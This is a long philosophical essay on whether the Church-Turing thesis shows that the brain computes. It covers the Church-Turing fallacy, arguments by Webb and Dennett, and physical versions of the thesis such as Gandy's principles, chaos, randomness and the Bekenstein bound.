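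The planet shows most clearly that a process can be non-algorithmic and still computable. Take a planet whose orbit is an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.1, which means that it is slightly elongated. To find the planet's position at a given time, astronomers first work out an angle *M*, which grows steadily with time from zero at the point nearest the sun. They then need a second angle, *E*, that satisfies Kepler's equation:

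*E* = *M* + 0.1 × sin *E*.

There is no simple formula for *E*, but a clerk can start with the guess *E* = *M*, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, and use the result as the next guess. When *M* is an angle of 1 radian, the guesses are 1, 1.0841, 1.0884 and 1.0886, after which the fourth decimal place stops changing. The clerk can then work out the planet's position from *E* by ordinary trigonometry. These steps are an algorithm for predicting where the planet will be, but the planet does not follow an algorithm to get there.

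After a random process such as a hundred coin tosses, there is a Turing machine that prints exactly those results, because its table can contain them. The machine is no use for prediction, since nobody could have known beforehand which of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible machines it would be. Horsten and Roelants imagine a device that measures the spin of one electron after another for ever and records one of two results each time. They think it very unlikely, at first sight, that a Turing machine could compute the resulting function. Whether nature contains true randomness is a question for physics, but if the results are truly random, the series has no chance of being computable. Even so, the device would not be an oracle, because its results would not answer the halting problem or any other question chosen in advance.

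A cook who decides by eye that a cake is done may also be following no rule that anyone could write down. Many people would call that judgement non-algorithmic, and they may be right in the sense that applies to the planet, but the judgement could still be computable. Someone could discover a function that gives the cook's verdict for each colour, smell and baking time, and a Turing machine might be able to compute it.

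## Why the thesis does not show that the brain computes

A cook who judges by eye that a cake is done is using a brain, and a brain is a physical mechanism. Many writers have thought that the Church-Turing thesis settles the rest. Their argument, written out in full, goes roughly like this:

1. The brain is a mechanism that responds to its inputs in a regular way, so some function describes how its outputs depend on its inputs.
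2. Every function that has an effective method is Turing-computable (the Church-Turing thesis).
3. Therefore, a Turing machine can compute the brain's function.
4. Therefore, the brain is a kind of computer.

Step 3 does not follow. The thesis is about functions that have an effective method, and the first premise does not imply that the brain's function has one. The missing premise is that the brain follows an effective method. If that is true, the rest of the argument works.

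Step 3 alone needs only a weaker premise. If the brain's function has an effective method that the brain does not use, a Turing machine can still compute the function. But step 4 then fails, just as a planet is not a computer merely because astronomers can calculate its position. The thesis does not supply the extra premise in either its stronger or its weaker form.

The philosopher Jack Copeland named this mistake the *Church-Turing fallacy*. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, describes it as inferring computationalism, the view that computations in the brain explain mental capacities, from the thesis and the view that the mind is a mechanism. It is also a fallacy to infer from the same premises the weaker conclusion that Turing machines can simulate those capacities, though either conclusion may still be true.

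In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini recounts finding the fallacy in his own encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence, published in 2006. The entry claimed that if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers can perform any computation "and can reproduce mental processes". Piccinini had originally written two sentences, the first about computation only and the second beginning with the further condition that mental processes are computational. During editing, the two sentences were merged and that condition, which the argument needs as a premise, was lost.

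### From neural networks to the whole brain

The theory in Piccinini's lost condition is the one Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Biophysicists were already studying networks of neurons mathematically, but according to Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, McCulloch and Pitts were the first to use logic and computation to understand neural activity, and through it the mind. In their networks, an idealised neuron either fires or does not fire at each step, depending on which of its inputs have just fired. A neuron that needs both of its two inputs to fire acts like the word "and", and one that needs only one of them acts like "or". These networks are less powerful than Turing machines, but become equally powerful when connected to an unlimited tape.

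McCulloch and Pitts thought that this result gave the Church-Turing thesis a "psychological justification". If brains are networks of this kind, and people can calculate only what their brains can compute, then people cannot calculate more than Turing machines can. Piccinini rejects the argument because it depends on a theory of the brain that was not plausible even in 1943. Rejecting it does not weaken the thesis, since the case for the thesis never depended on neurons.

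The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1951 that McCulloch and Pitts had proved that a suitable finite network can realise "anything that can be completely and unambiguously put into words". If so, a network could produce any behaviour that people can describe exactly. Piccinini considers von Neumann's claim perhaps the earliest instance of the fallacy, though he finds the wording ambiguous. If von Neumann meant a description consisting of instructions that a clerk could follow, he was right, provided the network has a tape. But the claim then applies to the brain only if someone has already shown that the brain's behaviour has such a description. If he meant any exact description, the claim is false. For example, "1 if program p halts on input x, and 0 if it does not" describes a function completely and unambiguously, but no such network can compute it, even with a tape.

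In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann treats the basic elements of an organism as "black boxes" that give definite responses to definite stimuli, and he acknowledges the limitations of this approach. A finite network of elements with finitely many such responses would be computable, but this would follow from an assumption about neurons, which biologists would have to test.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a more sweeping claim in 1990. They wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard digital computer, with the right program and enough time and memory, can compute "any rule-governed input–output function" and can therefore display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". The halting function is a counterexample. A device that computed it would show a green light when given a program and an input on which the program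 halts, and a red light when the program would run for ever. Its responses would be rule-governed and systematic, but no standard digital computer can produce them all, however much time and memory it has. Copeland points out in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that Turing's results entail the opposite of what the Churchlands thought.

One could reply that by "rule-governed" the Churchlands meant governed by rules that a clerk could follow. Their claim about functions would then be true, but it would no longer cover every systematic pattern of responses, and someone would have to show that the brain's responses are governed by such rules. The Churchlands had stated the missing premise in 1983, when they wrote that they were assuming "with some safety" that what the mind-brain does is computable. The argument is valid with that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests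 that the assumption seemed safe to them because they took it to mean only that the brain's responses are systematic. But the argument needs "computable" in the thesis's sense, and whether what the brain does is computable in that sense is the point in dispute.

Searle and Guttenplan set equally loose conditions. Searle asks only for "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps". The three-step oracle procedure for the halting problem is a precise set of steps, but no Turing machine can carry it out. Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He does not think that the brain is a computer, so he stops at step 3, but he still needs a premise to reach it.

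Guttenplan requires the brain's inputs and outputs to be "well-behaved enough" for mathematical relationships to describe them. One of Copeland's imaginary machines shows why this condition is too weak. The machine represents numbers by exact amounts of electric charge and tests whether *x* = *y*, a very simple mathematical relationship. It reverses the sign of the charge for *y*, adds it to the charge for *x*, and prints 1 if the result is zero and 0 if it is not.

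A Turing machine cannot do this for every pair of numbers, even if it has programs for calculating the digits of both. If the numbers differ, it will eventually detect the difference. But if their first million digits agree, a later digit may still differ, so it can never tell from the digits alone that the numbers are equal. Copeland's machine needs charges of unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature. The example still refutes the general principle that Guttenplan relies on, because a Turing machine cannot work with every mathematical description.

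### The agreement of formalisms and the equivalence fallacy

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave a more specific reason in 1980 for thinking that Turing machines set the limit for all mechanisms. The formalisms of Turing, Church, Post, Markov and others, which he called a "large zoo of different formulations of maximal classes of machines", all define the same set of functions. Newell concluded that there is a most general kind of machine, and that no determinate physical mechanism can produce a function outside this set.

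The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this inference the "equivalence fallacy". The formalisms were all attempts to define an effective method, so their agreement is evidence about what a person can calculate by rote, not about what a machine might do by other means. Similarly, if every French dictionary lists the same words, that is good evidence about French, but it does not show that other languages have no words of their own.

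Logicians have described machines stronger than Turing machines, including oracle machines and accelerating machines. These are missing from Newell's zoo of formulations only because they do not carry out effective methods, so it would not help Newell to reply that so many independent attempts would have turned up something stronger if it existed. Nobody has built one of these machines, which is some evidence about what physics allows, but that evidence is unrelated to the agreement between Church and Turing.

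Newell used his conclusion to argue that artificial intelligence is possible. He reasoned that a universal machine with the right instructions can behave like any other system, including a generally intelligent one. Copeland correctly objects that this works only if general intelligence does not depend on uncomputable functions or on physical processes that no Turing machine can simulate. But artificial intelligence is still possible if at least one possible intelligent system is Turing-computable, even if people are not. Researchers can look for evidence of this by trying to write intelligent programs, and they do not need the Church-Turing thesis to interpret the results.

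### Webb's argument from finite minds

The philosopher Judson Webb tried in 1980 to supply the missing premise by extending Turing's analysis from the clerk to the whole person. In Piccinini's account, he argued that anyone who denies that a human being is a Turing machine must reject at least one of these conditions:

1. A person has only finitely many internal states, mental or physical.
2. A person can tell apart only finitely many states of the environment.
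3. A person's present state and surroundings determine the next state, which is how memory works.
4. There are finitely many basic behaviours, and a person's present state and surroundings determine which one occurs.

If all four were true, a finite table could describe a person, much as four lines describe the machine that checks for an even row of 1s. Piccinini adds that the person must go through only finitely many states and basic behaviours in a finite time, unlike the accelerating Turing machine.

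Webb took his first two conditions from Turing, whose clerk must never confuse one state of mind or symbol with another. This is a requirement for calculating by rule, and Piccinini objects that it implies nothing about people doing something else. Neuroscientists ordinarily describe neural mechanisms using continuous quantities, which have infinitely many possible values. Webb suggested that physics might limit the environment to finitely many states, but gave no reason to believe that it does.

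The other two conditions have no better support. Webb defended the one about basic behaviours by saying it is hard to imagine that anything other than simple mechanical organisms existed at the dawn of evolution. Piccinini replies that this is hardly conclusive. He also doubts that the condition about memory would explain much, because a computable function could describe what memory does without being relevant to how it works.

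Webb may be right about the number of states. Neurons are noisy, and very small differences between their states may not affect anything a person does. But this would be a discovery about brains, and Turing's analysis of the clerk provides no evidence for it. Turing did not think that following rules was all there is to thinking. In 1948 he called following rules "discipline", and wrote that discipline "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He called the other ingredient initiative, and proposed investigating it in people and then trying to copy it in machines.

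A simpler argument avoids most of Webb's conditions. If a person can receive only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a lifetime and give only finitely many responses, a finite table could list the response to every possible history of inputs. Any function with a finite table is Turing-computable. Copeland accepts this for machines with a bounded number of states, but replies that there may be no effective way to work out the table's entries except by running the machine.

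If a device correctly answered the halting question for the first million programs and then wore out, some Turing machine would have all million answers in its table, just as some Turing machine has the results of any hundred coin tosses. But this doesn't show how the device found the answers, or what it would have done if it had lasted longer. In the same way, a finite table of a person's responses would not show that the brain computes. The argument from finite tables doesn't even use the Church-Turing thesis, because mathematicians can prove that such tables are computable.

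### Dennett's argument from unexplained intelligence

Daniel Dennett's 1978 argument begins with a rule about good explanations in psychology. A psychologist may divide the mind into intelligent parts, but must go on to divide those into simpler ones, until the simplest parts need no intelligence. A theory that explains vision by a little man in the head who watches a screen explains nothing, because the little man's own vision still needs explaining. Philosophers call such a figure a *homunculus*.

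Dennett thought this rule, together with the Church-Turing thesis, limits psychological theories to what Turing machines can compute. The thesis concerns tasks that "any fool can do", and the simplest parts of a good psychological theory perform tasks that "presuppose no intelligence". He took these two kinds of task to be much the same, so the simplest parts would carry out only effective procedures, which are Turing-computable by the thesis. A theory that went beyond Turing machines would therefore rely on a homunculus, unless the thesis is false.

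Piccinini concedes much of this. Suppose a psychologist's theory is that people solve a certain kind of problem by following an effective procedure that no Turing machine can carry out. If the psychologist cannot give the instructions, Dennett is right to complain that the theory contains an unexplained intelligence. If the psychologist can explain mechanically how people follow the procedure, it is a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis. So the thesis does constrain theories that consist of effective procedures.

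But psychological theories do not have to consist of procedures. Piccinini argues that explaining behaviour by a procedure is only one kind of mechanistic explanation. In general, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does and how they are organised. The explanation of digestion, for example, describes acid, enzymes and muscles, none of which is intelligent or follows instructions. The psychologist Fred Attneave stated the rule against homunculi in 1961 without mentioning effective procedures or the thesis.

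Copeland disputes the step from "needs no intelligence" to "effective". The clerk's rote work needs no intelligence, but it does not follow that the clerk could do everything that needs none. An oven can bake a cake without intelligence, but a clerk cannot bake one with pencil and paper. Copeland's own example is the addition of two exact charges, which would be a purely physical event that a Turing machine could not reproduce for every pair of real numbers. Dennett's rule against homunculi is a good one, but it excludes unexplained intelligence, which a mechanism that no Turing machine can simulate need not contain.

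### What the thesis does imply about the brain

The Church-Turing thesis implies that if the brain follows an effective procedure, a Turing machine can carry out that procedure too. So anyone who thinks the brain works by exact rules that a clerk could carry out on paper cannot also hold that it computes more than a Turing machine can.

The thesis covers long division, which a person does by consciously following an algorithm that a digital computer can also follow. Searle uses this example in his "Primal Story", a sympathetic account of why computationalism appeals to people, which he gives before arguing against it. In the story, the example makes it seem reasonable to suppose that many unconscious processes, such as those behind vision and the understanding of language, are also computations, and that programmers could discover them by simulation. This is a sensible hypothesis to investigate,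 but the thesis does not cover it, and being able to do sums by rule is weak evidence that people also recognise faces by rule.

There are two ways in which the brain could fail to compute Turing-computable functions. It might compute other functions, which would make it a hypercomputer, or it might not compute at all. Piccinini takes the latter possibility seriously and observes that, as of 2007, much of the most rigorous work in theoretical neuroscience gave computation no role in explaining what neurons do. A brain that does not compute may or may not be one that a Turing machine can simulate. Copeland distinguishes five positions in all:

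| Does the brain compute? | Can a machine simulate it perfectly? | Who holds this view |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, a Turing machine can | Supporters of the traditional computational theory of mind |
| Yes | Only a hypercomputer can | Copeland argues that it is possible |
| No | Yes, a Turing machine can | Searle |
| No | Only a hypercomputer can | Copeland argues that it is possible |
| No | No machine can | Apparently the physicist Roger Penrose |

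The Church-Turing thesis is compatible with every row, because no row implies that a person can calculate an uncomputable function by rote. In 1949 Max Newman, a mathematician who knew Turing's work well, took part in a discussion with Turing and others at the University of Manchester. According to the notes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he said that the mind/machine problem "cannot be solved logically" and that people would have to work on it experimentally.

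### The best defence of the inference

Perhaps the people who argue from the thesis to the brain have a premise about physics in mind but leave it unstated. The philosopher Vann McGee comes close to stating one. He wrote in 1991 that human beings are finite systems whose behaviour comes from "the mechanical operation of natural forces", and concluded that, according to Church's thesis, a Turing machine ought to be able to simulate that behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 1996 that there is good reason to think the laws of physics are computable, so it should be possible to simulate human behaviour computationally.

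Piccinini criticises McGee and Chalmers for leaving "simulate" unclear. A weather program simulates the weather only approximately, while a universal Turing machine reproduces another machine's computation exactly. He thinks their appeal to the thesis commits them to the exact sense. This seems fair to McGee, but less so to Chalmers, whose premise in that passage is about physics. If the laws of physics are computable, and the brain's physical state is available in a form that a Turing machine can use, there is a reasonable argument for step 3. But the evidence for it would come from physics, and the 1936 thesis would add very little.

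Recent work on whether AI systems could be conscious makes the same point. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, discusses computational functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its role in a computation. The report says this is probably the dominant view among computer scientists, partly because of reasoning that draws on the Church-Turing thesis. It names the Church-Turing fallacy and warns that the original thesis does not support computational functionalism. According to the report, the reasoning relies mainly on a physical version of the thesis, on which a Turing machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes.

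The two theses are still easy to confuse. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) separates the original thesis from an "Extended or Physical" thesis, on which a Turing machine can efficiently simulate every physically possible process. This avoids the fallacy, but the second thesis combines a claim about what machines can compute with a claim about how fast they can do it. A brain could be computable in principle and still be far too complex for any computer to simulate in a reasonable time.

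Chandaria and colleagues keep these apart. On their account, computational functionalism rests on three claims that people can dispute separately:

1. A Turing machine can, in principle, simulate the relevant activity of the brain.
2. Hardware that people could actually build can run the simulation.
3. The simulation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on.

The claim about hardware seems to belong to a different question. If mental states are computational, they would remain so even if nobody could build a computer large enough to run them. The claim still matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to build a computational mind. The other two claims correspond to the gaps in the original argument. Step 3 requires the brain's activity to be computable, and step 4 requires a reason to think that a computation reproducing this activity is also what makes it mental.

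## Whether the laws of physics make the brain computable

If the Church-Turing thesis cannot show that the brain's activity is computable, a claim about physics might. The argument is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system, and the brain is a physical system, so a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) present a version of this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* in order to reject it. Their version uses the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite system that physics allows.

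The repaired argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on its premise about physics. Several claims are called the "physical Church-Turing thesis", and they have very different consequences for brains.

### Five claims about machines and physical systems

Robin Gandy, a logician and Turing's only doctoral student, was perhaps the first to explicitly separate Turing's claim about people from a claim about machines. In 1980 he used the name *Thesis M* for the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. He argued for it only for discrete deterministic machines, which go from one definite state to the next without any chance involved.

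Piccinini distinguishes a *modest* physical thesis from a *bold* one. The modest thesis is that any function a physical system can compute is Turing-computable. The bold thesis covers everything physical systems do, whether or not they are computing. Piccinini defends the modest thesis in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (2011), where a process counts as computing only if a finite observer could use it to find the values of a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* expands this into six conditions. The user must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error, choose the input, repeat the process, and state the rule that links inputs to outputs without referring to the process itself. The device must also be physically possible to build, and it must not break down before it finishes.

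The *Deutsch-Wolfram thesis* is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any stated accuracy. It combines Deutsch's proposal with one that Stephen Wolfram made in the same year. The stronger *total thesis* is that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour, including the answers to open-ended questions such as whether the solar system is stable.

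| Claim | What it covers | What it would imply about brains |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis M, as Gandy defended it | Discrete deterministic machines that calculate | If the brain is a machine of this kind, the functions it calculates are Turing-computable |
| Modest thesis | All physical systems that compute | If the brain computes, it is not a hypercomputer |
| Bold thesis | Everything that any physical system does | The brain's outputs depend on its inputs in a Turing-computable way, whether or not it computes |
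| Deutsch-Wolfram thesis | All finite physical systems, to any stated accuracy | A Turing machine can simulate the brain as closely as anyone likes |
| Total thesis | Every question about every physical system | A Turing machine can also answer questions such as whether a pattern of brain activity would ever die out |

Thesis M and the modest thesis apply to the brain only if someone has shown that it computes. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) explains why this is difficult. The engineers who build a laptop decide in advance which of its physical states stand for which symbols, but nobody has done this for a brain. The same physical system can often count as carrying out infinitely many different computations, depending on how symbols are assigned to its states. The brain also fits the conditions for usability poorly, because an experimenter can't return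 it to an earlier state and ask the same question again.

The other three claims would supply the missing premise about simulation, but they would not show that the brain is a computer. Piccinini calls the bold thesis a "Pyrrhic victory" for computationalism because it applies to stomachs as much as to brains, so it can't explain what is special about minds. His objection seems right, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a simulation is possible.

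### Gandy's argument

Gandy's is the most careful argument for any of these claims. He first claims that every discrete deterministic machine satisfies four principles, then proves that Turing machines can compute whatever such machines compute. In *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) illustrate the principles with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, all the cells update together according to fixed rules about their eight neighbours. For example, a cell that is on turns off if fewer than two of its neighbours are on.

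In words, the four principles are:

1. *Form of description.* A set of states and a rule that leads from each state to the next are enough to describe the machine. In the Game of Life, a state is the whole pattern of on and off cells.
2. *Limited hierarchy.* The machine's parts can have parts of their own, and so on, but the complexity of this structure has a fixed limit. A grid can be as large as one likes, yet a simple list of neighbouring cells describes it.
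3. *Unique reassembly.* Every state consists of basic parts of a limited number of types, which fit together in only one way.
4. *Local causation.* What happens to each part depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size.

Gandy based the principle of local causation on the physical assumptions that basic parts have a minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light. In a given time, then, signals can reach a part only from a limited region, which can hold only a limited number of other parts.

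The Game of Life is a simple example of why computability follows. A cell and its eight neighbours can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so a table with 512 lines covers every case. A clerk can go through the grid one cell at a time, look up each pattern and write the new grid on a fresh sheet. This is slower than changing all the cells at once but gives the same result. Gandy proved that something similar is possible for every machine that satisfies his principles. His result goes well beyond Turing's analysis of the clerk, who changes one symbol at a time, because an unlimited number of parts can change together in Gandy's machines.

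Gandy's theorem would apply to a brain that satisfied all four principles. Neurons are large enough, and their signals are far slower than light. But their voltages appear to vary continuously, and chance seems to affect them. Gandy left out continuous and random systems, so his theorem covers networks of idealised neurons like those of McCulloch and Pitts, but extending it to real brains requires a further argument.

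### Machines that escape the principles

Gandy excluded "essentially analogue" machines, which work with continuous quantities. He also regretted that his fourth principle fails under Newton's physics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers that travel at any speed.

In *Physical Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir describe discrete machines whose behavior is also uncomputable. In one example, two machines share a tape but not a clock. One prints only 1s and the other only 0s. Suppose that after the nth 1, the second machine has time to print a 0 if and only if Turing machine number n halts. If numbers 1 and 3 halt and number 2 does not, the tape begins 10110. The complete tape would record the halting function.

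Copeland and Shagrir imagine a universe in which the time intervals follow an uncomputable pattern, and the example's uncomputability comes entirely from those intervals. Neurons also have no common clock, but a lack of synchrony does not make a system uncomputable if a Turing machine can compute the delays. There is no evidence that delays between neurons encode the halting function.

General relativity provides a more interesting exception. Some solutions of its equations describe a spacetime in which a computer can run forever while only an hour passes for an observer on another path. The observer can then solve the halting problem in the same way as the accelerating Turing machine, by writing 0, sending a program to the computer, and changing the 0 to a 1 if the computer signals that the program has halted.

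Copeland and colleagues argue that this pair of machines is discrete and deterministic, since its starting state determines the answer. Gandy's theorem doesn't cover the pair because his first principle requires each state to follow from the one before. When the program runs forever, the distant computer has no last state from which the final 0 could follow. This is a gap in Gandy's argument if physics allows such machines.

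In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) conclude that quantum effects rule out relativistic hypercomputers. In the simplest case, the observer accelerates to give the computer more time to run, but acceleration also makes empty space seem hot. An observer who can survive only up to some temperature can therefore speed up the computation only by a finite factor in any finite time. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several other kinds of spacetime. Their analysis assumes that the observer and the computer both have physical bodies. In any case, Piccinini sees little reason to think that neural mechanisms can use such exotic resources.

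### Continuous quantities

Deutsch saw that no Turing machine can perfectly simulate a system with continuous quantities, such as the voltages of neurons, because most of the system's states cannot be written exactly on a tape. So he stated his principle for a universal quantum computer instead. Quantum computers may be faster at some tasks, but they can compute only the functions that Turing machines can.

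If simulation has to be exact, Turing machines cannot simulate a falling stone either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every position the stone passes through corresponds to an uncomputable number. One could imagine a rod whose length in metres, written in binary, encodes the values of the halting function. Anyone who measured the rod exactly could determine whether any given program halts. But this would require unlimited precision, and there is no evidence that anyone can make or measure such a rod. Designs for neural networks with infinitely precise connections have the same problem, because ordinary noise would destroy that precision.

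The usual standard for continuous quantities is approximation with a guarantee. As Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions*, explains, a real number is computable if a procedure can produce, for every whole number *n*, a fraction that differs from it by at most 2⁻ⁿ. For example, take a simple model of a neuron in which a disturbance of 10 millivolts fades away, and in which the proportion left after 10 milliseconds is e^(−0.5). A clerk can calculate this from a series:

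1 − 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.0208 + 0.0026 − 0.0003 + …

The first five terms give 0.6068, or 6.068 millivolts. In a series like this one, the error is always smaller than the first term left out, so the result is within 0.003 millivolts of the true value. The clerk can never write down all the digits, but can add terms until there are as many as anyone studying the neuron could use.

Without the guarantee, any calculation would count as approximating any system, because the error could be arbitrarily large. The guarantee is harder to give for neurons, which fire when their voltage reaches a threshold. If the voltage were exactly at the threshold, no finite number of correct digits would determine whether the neuron fires, just as no finite number of digits can establish that two real numbers are equal. In a noisy neuron, however, the probability of firing rises smoothly as the voltage approaches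 the threshold, and a simulation can approximate that probability. So continuity rules out an exact simulation of the brain but gives little reason to doubt that an approximate one is possible.

### Chaos and the cost of prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Here is a simple example in which they grow tenfold every second. Start with a number between 0 and 1. Each second, multiply it by ten and drop the whole-number part. This moves every digit one place to the left and removes the first:

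- at the start: 0.14159265…
- after one second: 0.41592653…
- after two seconds: 0.15926535…
- after five seconds: 0.26535897…

Suppose someone has measured the starting number to five decimal places, as 0.14159. The forecast for three seconds later is 0.59, with two correct digits. At five seconds all the measured digits have gone, and there is nothing left to base a forecast on. A forecast with two correct digits after *t* seconds requires *t* + 2 digits at the start:

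| Length of forecast | Digits needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12 |
| 11 seconds | 13 |
| 1 minute | 62 |
| 1 hour | 3,602 |

Predicting each further second requires one more digit of data. The calculation stays easy, but no instrument can measure anything to 62 decimal places, so in practice the system is unpredictable beyond the first several seconds.

It is still computable. The starting number above is π − 3, and a Turing machine can produce as many digits of π as needed to work out the state after an hour or a century. For any other starting number, the same short program works if someone supplies enough digits. Piccinini uses chaos to argue that it is "far from true" that computers can approximate every physical system. He is right about the forecasts scientists can make, but the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis does not require anyone to have the data.

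Landgrebe and Smith also object that the necessary data cannot be obtained. Simulating a particular brain from the laws of quantum mechanics would require its exact equation, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and would not predict what happens in an open environment. These are good reasons to expect that nobody will ever forecast a person's thoughts for long. But Landgrebe and Smith explicitly do not claim that the dynamics of such a system would be uncomputable once known, so their objection is compatible with the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis. They also note, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and not a theorem.

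They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible. This doesn't follow, because an intelligent machine need not accurately model anyone's brain. Even if a simulation of one person's brain soon diverged from what the person actually did, it might still behave as that person could have behaved.

### Randomness

An endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be uncomputable. The chance that the first *n* tosses match a given computable sequence of heads and tails is 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million after twenty tosses and shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. There are infinitely many computable sequences, but we can list them all, just as we can list the machines that compute them. The chance that the endless series matches any particular sequence on the list is zero, and the chances for all the sequences on such a list add up to zero.

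On most interpretations of quantum mechanics, events such as the decay of an atom are truly random. If so, the bold thesis is false when taken literally, and the brain may be a counterexample to it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a random process does not compute anything, because its user cannot choose a question, repeat the process to check the answer, or say in advance which function the results belong to. So randomness does not count against the modest thesis.

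One might still suspect that an ordinary computer could do more with the help of random tosses. Suppose that a coin-tossing machine gives the right yes-or-no answer to every question of some kind with a probability of at least 3/4. A machine without a coin can find the same answers:

1. Start with *n* = 1.
2. List all 2ⁿ possible sequences of *n* tosses, and run the coin-tossing machine for *n* steps on each of them.
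3. If more than half of the sequences have led to "yes", answer "yes". If more than half have led to "no", answer "no".
4. Otherwise add 1 to *n* and go back to step 2.

As the number of tosses grows, the share of toss sequences that lead to the right answer approaches a probability of at least 3/4, so it must eventually pass one half. The share that lead to the wrong answer can never exceed 1/4. A machine without a coin can therefore find the right answer by trying every sequence, so the coin doesn't add to the functions a machine can compute. It may save time, because trying every sequence takes 1,024 runs for ten tosses and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

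The proof assumes a fair coin. If the probability of heads were an uncomputable number whose digits encoded the halting function, someone could estimate those digits from a very long series of tosses. But as with the rod, the device would have to contain the answers from the start.

A simulation of a random system can't be expected to match it event by event. Pérez Castillo similarly considers a random process reproducible if repeated experiments give a stable distribution of results. A simulated neuron would have to fire with the right probability in each situation, and a Turing machine can calculate that probability if the laws that determine it are computable.

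### Uncomputable questions in physics

Physicists and mathematicians have found cases in which uncomputable results come from computable starting points. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published one of the best known in 1981, using the three-dimensional wave equation, which describes sound, among other things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they showed that a wave can start from computable conditions and later behave in ways that contradict the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis. The wave's later height depends on how steep it was at the start as well as how high. Very low ripples can be very steep, so a close approximation to the starting heights does not guarantee a close approximation later.

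Nobody knows whether the starting conditions that Pour-El and Richards used can exist in nature. They seem unlikely to occur in neurons, because the standard equation for the passive spread of voltage along a nerve fibre resembles the heat equation and smooths out ripples.

A more recent result is about the *spectral gap* of a material, the gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Some materials have no gap because their possible energies continue upwards from the lowest without a break, and this greatly affects their properties. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can take a description of how a material's neighbouring particles interact and always determine whether the material has a gap. Their proof encodes the halting problem in the interactions, so an algorithm for the spectral gap would also solve the halting problem.

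The proof is about infinite two-dimensional lattices of atoms, but Copeland and colleagues explain that it has consequences for finite ones. As a lattice grows, it can switch from having no gap to having one, and no algorithm can compute the size at which this happens. But a computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of a single lattice of known size to any accuracy. The uncomputable question covers lattices of unlimited size, whereas a brain has a definite size. Cubitt has also acknowledged that the materials in the proof are rather artificial.

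The spectral gap is therefore a bigger problem for the total thesis than for the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis. A Turing machine can simulate a universal Turing machine step by step for any length of time, but no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether the universal machine will ever halt. Similarly, a computer might be able to simulate a brain for any length of time even if some questions about what the brain would do over an unlimited future had no general solution.

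Copeland and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence against the bold thesis in 2018, but they consider both it and the modest thesis open questions. Pérez Castillo relies on a much narrower assumption, that for every reproducible laboratory procedure with exact instructions, some Turing machine gives the same reports. This would cover an experiment in which a neuroscientist shows an animal a picture from a list and counts how often a neuron fires, with a distribution of counts in place of a single report. Pérez Castillo doesn't claim to have proved the assumption, and accepts that a single reproducible experiment whose reports no Turing machine could match would refute it. The assumption is hardly needed when the list of possible inputs and reports is finite.

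### The brain as a finite system

Any function with finitely many inputs is Turing-computable because some Turing machine has all the answers in its table. This is true even if the function is part of an uncomputable one, and even if nobody knows which machine has the answers.

Physics may make the brain finite in the relevant sense. The *Bekenstein bound* is a theoretical limit on how many different states a system of a given size and energy can have. In the form that Borsten and Kim give for a black hole, which reaches the limit, and with the physical constants written out, it is

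ln *N* ≤ π*ED*/ħ*c*,

where *N* is the number of states, *E* the energy, *D* the diameter, *c* the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. For a brain with a mass of 1.4 kilograms, inside a sphere 17 centimetres across, the sum goes as follows:

1. The energy is *mc*² = 1.4 × (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁷ joules.
2. The product ħ*c* is about 3.16 × 10⁻²⁶ joule-metres.
3. So ln *N* is at most π × 1.26 × 10¹⁷ × 0.17 / (3.16 × 10⁻²⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁴².
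4. Dividing by ln 2, which is about 0.69, converts this to roughly 3 × 10⁴² bits.

A real brain must have far fewer usable states, since the limit counts all the energy in its mass and allows for its collapse into a black hole. But the argument requires only a finite number. If the possible inputs to a person's senses over a lifetime are also finite in number, a finite table could list all the person's responses. This gives some physical support to Judson Webb's assumptions about finite states.

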